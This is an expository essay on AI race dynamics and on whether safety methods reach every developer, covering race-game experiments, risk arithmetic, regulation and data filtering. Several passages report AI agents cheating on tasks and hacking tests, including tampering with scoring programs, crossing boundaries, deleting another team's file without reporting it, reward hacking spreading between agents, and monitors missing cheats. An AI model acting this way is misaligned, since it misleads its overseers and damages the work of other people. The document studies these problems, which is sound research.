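Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and had each play a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more each round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

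The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But winners, and only winners, could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Even at the highest maximum, a player could gain by being slightly reckless. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win with only a 10% risk of a setback, averaging about 99 points. Each player would average 59 points if both always chose Safe and about 7 if both always chose Unsafe. The players therefore had the same incentive as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model to get slightly ahead of a careful rival.

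The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference (the effect size was −0.03, measured in standard deviations between players). Players' general taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

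The lowest risk level did differ from the other two, by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, which are small to moderate effects. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference between risk levels was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

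The opponent's previous move mattered more. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. This fits the fear that carelessness spreads between rivals. It also gives some support to Amodei's hope for a race to the top, because players were more careful after a rival had been careful.

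The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step a player was behind. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if players' first-round choices are excluded. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, with players who were ahead more likely to choose it again. One reason may be that Unsafe moves players forward faster, so habitual risk-takers tend to be ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as proof of cause and effect.

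Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Telling a model to play as a cautious or a daring executive could change its rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, so the figures probably reflect the instructions more than any settled attitude to risk.

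This study also varied the number of competitors. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as players were added. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition. Some models may not have followed the game. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time.

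None of these games can show how a company would behave. The human players always had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show whether more rivals would make them more careless, or whether they would have taken fewer risks alone. Their setbacks hurt only themselves, whereas the AI debate is mostly about danger to other people. The players could see their exact risk on the screen, but a company has to estimate its risk and has commercial reasons to guess low. Unlike the players, a company also faces staff who can object, customers who can leave and governments that can intervene. Companies' own records would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether safety tests become shorter after a rival releases a new model.

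## Whether safety methods reach every group that can build AI

A safety method protects people only from the systems that use it. Even if a researcher published a method tomorrow that worked perfectly, every group able to build a dangerous system would still have to hear of it, afford it, want it, and keep using it when customers or rivals made that inconvenient. If each group had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of these four conditions, about 66% of groups would adopt the method permanently, and the chance that ten groups all did so would be 1.5%. Even at 99% for each condition, the chance that all ten did so would be only 67%.

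### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safe. For instance, a model that checks its answers twice is slower, and one that refuses dangerous requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones.

Suppose a company's system has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost the company $300 million and everyone else $30 billion, and that a safety method would prevent the accident. On average, the method saves the company $3 million a year and everyone else $300 million. If the method costs $2 million a year, the company gains by adopting it, even if it cares about nobody else. If it costs $20 million, the company loses $17 million a year by adopting it, although the world would be far better off. The company might still pay because its staff insist or the law requires it, but rivalry makes that harder, especially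 if the method also reduces the company's lead.

Sometimes a safety method also improves the product, so companies have their own reason to adopt it. Training on human feedback spread through the industry without any law because it made chatbots more useful. Researchers can therefore do a lot of good by making a known method cheaper, even if they discover nothing new about safety. However, even a free safeguard will not persuade a group that wants the dangerous ability itself, such as criminals who want a model for hacking.

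### The arithmetic of many groups

Suppose each group has a 2% chance of a disastrous failure over some period, and the failures are independent. The chance that *n* groups all avoid disaster is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 2% for one group, about 18% for ten and about 64% for fifty, even though each group's own risk stays at 2%.

Suppose a safety method cuts a group's chance of failure from 2% to 0.2%. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster.

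| | One group | Ten groups | Fifty groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the method | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| Everybody uses it | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| One group in ten does without it | – | 4% | 17% |
| One group in ten does without it and has a 10% chance of failure | – | 12% | 46% |

If every group uses the method, ten groups together are about as dangerous as one group without it. But if five groups out of fifty don't use it, those five are more dangerous than the other 45 combined. The last row is probably the most realistic, because groups that reject a good safety method are likely to be careless in other ways.

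The failures may not be independent, since developers use similar training methods and much of the same data. If all fifty systems had exactly the same faults, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of a disaster would be 2% instead of 64%. But in a disaster every system would fail, leaving none to help contain the damage. A widely used safety method can also be a source of shared failure. If there is a 5% chance that the method has a hidden flaw that makes it useless everywhere, the overall risk with fifty users rises only from 10% to 12%. But if the method does have the flaw, the risk is 64% while everyone believes it is 10%.

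Current models from rival companies share some faults. Britain's AI Security Institute checked whether models cheated in its hacking tests by taking banned actions or going outside the limits of the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did this in roughly 8 to 14% of 475 runs each. The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to find cheating may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute thinks the behaviour depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, as well as on its ability.

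Faults can also spread between systems. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents, using six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem, at a rate of 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. These agents could all read each other's work, so the results apply most directly to teams of agents inside one organisation.

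A leader that can defend everyone else lowers the risk even if the other groups adopt nothing. Suppose one of the fifty groups has a system that stops nine in ten of the disasters the other 49 would cause. The total risk falls from 64% to 11%, nearly as low as if all fifty had adopted the method. Yudkowsky's circle hoped that the first Friendly machine would be this defender. But the defender has to stay well ahead, and some dangers may be impossible to block. It would also have great power over everyone it protected.

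### The unilateralist's curse

More groups can mean more harm even if all of them are careful and want what is best for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in a 2016 paper, calling the problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, but it could also help somebody build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

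The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each must judge whether it is a good idea. Some will overestimate its value. The person who goes ahead is usually the one who overestimated it most, so a larger group takes harmful actions more often.

Suppose that releasing a certain model's weights would do one unit of net harm. Each group that has such a model independently estimates the net benefit, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one unit, and releases the weights if its estimate is positive. A single group would wrongly release the weights 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group does so is 58% with five groups and 82% with ten. One release is enough to cause the harm, because nobody can recall the copies.

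Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position take into account that others have held back. They can compare their evidence, leave the decision to the group, or demand a stronger case before acting alone. If the ten groups average their estimates, and their errors are independent, they wrongly favour release less than 0.1% of the time. If they cannot talk to each other, they can bring the risk back down to 16% by each releasing only when they expect a benefit of more than about 1.1 units, but this rule also stops many releases that would have done good.

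Joliot's decision to keep publishing on fission in 1939 partly fits this pattern, though he also had his own reasons to publish. Companies often have commercial reasons for releasing model weights, and comparing estimates will not remove those reasons.

Only one group has to publish a safety method for all the others to learn of it, but each of them still has to decide to use it.

### How uneven current practice is

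Developers differ greatly in how well they control even a fault they all know about. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. Most of the figures below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

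| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although both come from Google. So a safety method can miss some products even within one company. Google may have learned how to reduce cheating only after it trained the earlier model, or it may have decided the work wasn't worth doing for that model. The scores don't show which explanation is right. Anthropic's two Opus models suggest that a company can improve quickly from one version to the next, though customers may keep using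 the older one.

Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. Such carelessness matters to businesses and is related to loss of control, but a low cheating score does not show that a model would be safe if it were far more capable or had a real chance to escape.

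The percentages are also imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, though the gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be due to chance. The models' ranking also changes from test to test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions attackers had hidden in material an agent reads. In the British institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's earlier models cheated less often than OpenAI's, but OpenAI has the top four places in Gray Swan's test.

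Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in demand for testing and in good relations with the companies it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It publishes the results but keeps the test questions private so developers cannot train on them.

### Making safeguards last in open-weight models

Users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests usually still contains the dangerous knowledge. In the arithmetic above, each person who can do this counts as another group.

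Since 2025, researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models knew little about the subject but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

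Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, a very small safety tax. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as the filtered models, and a model of that size may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

OpenAI also filtered some dangerous material from the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still less capable in both areas than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, and at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. This was a reasonable argument for releasing gpt-oss, but it is weaker as a general rule,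 because each developer can point to the last developer's release and add a little more dangerous capability.

Filtering training data probably works best for specialised knowledge that few customers need. Hacking is a harder case because it relies on the same programming skill that makes a model valuable, so removing that skill would make the model much less useful. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't change models that people have already downloaded.

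### How far the rules reach

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
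- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formal self-regulation. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, and as Gan points out, companies need not publish the audit results. So if an auditor finds a fault that other developers share, those developers may never hear of it. The six companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could spread good methods among them.

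The companies have since met with the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies keep at least this part of the promise.

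Audits might lead companies to do more safety research, but results from Gan's model of three racing labs suggest that they would lose some of the benefit by going faster. When each lab in the model raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, it also raises capability research from 50% to 75%, because speed has become less dangerous. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would be about 4% if the labs did the same safety research under a common rule on speed. The scenario is invented, but people in other fields also offset part of a safety improvement by taking more risk.

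Three American states have gone further than the Accord by passing laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, an article by The Paypers. That maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a safety framework under the New York law, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits.

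China is still planning its AI rules. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Every other developer, American or foreign |
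| California | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety frameworks from the larger companies, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days | Developers whose models use less computing power; smaller companies escape the extra duties |
| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety frameworks, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Companies with less revenue |
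| Illinois, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to New York's, and yearly independent audits from 2028 | Smaller developers |
| China's plans | Not yet settled | Safety standards from development to use | Probably developers with no business in China |

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign the accord, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both companies are large enough to matter to the spread of AI, whether or not they build the most capable models.

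California's computing threshold also misses some capable models. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, but its training used about a seventeenth of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. As training becomes more efficient, more models of a given ability will fall below a fixed threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover more small companies that pose little danger. A threshold based on tested abilities would match the danger more closely, though someone would first have to test models from developers too small for the law to cover.

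State laws are also hard to enforce against a foreign company that gives its model away and has no staff or property in the United States. Chinese rules could matter more, because Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. If China required developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data, every downloaded copy of the resulting models would have that protection. Neither country can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The American rules also place their main duties on large developers, not on a person who alters a copy at home.
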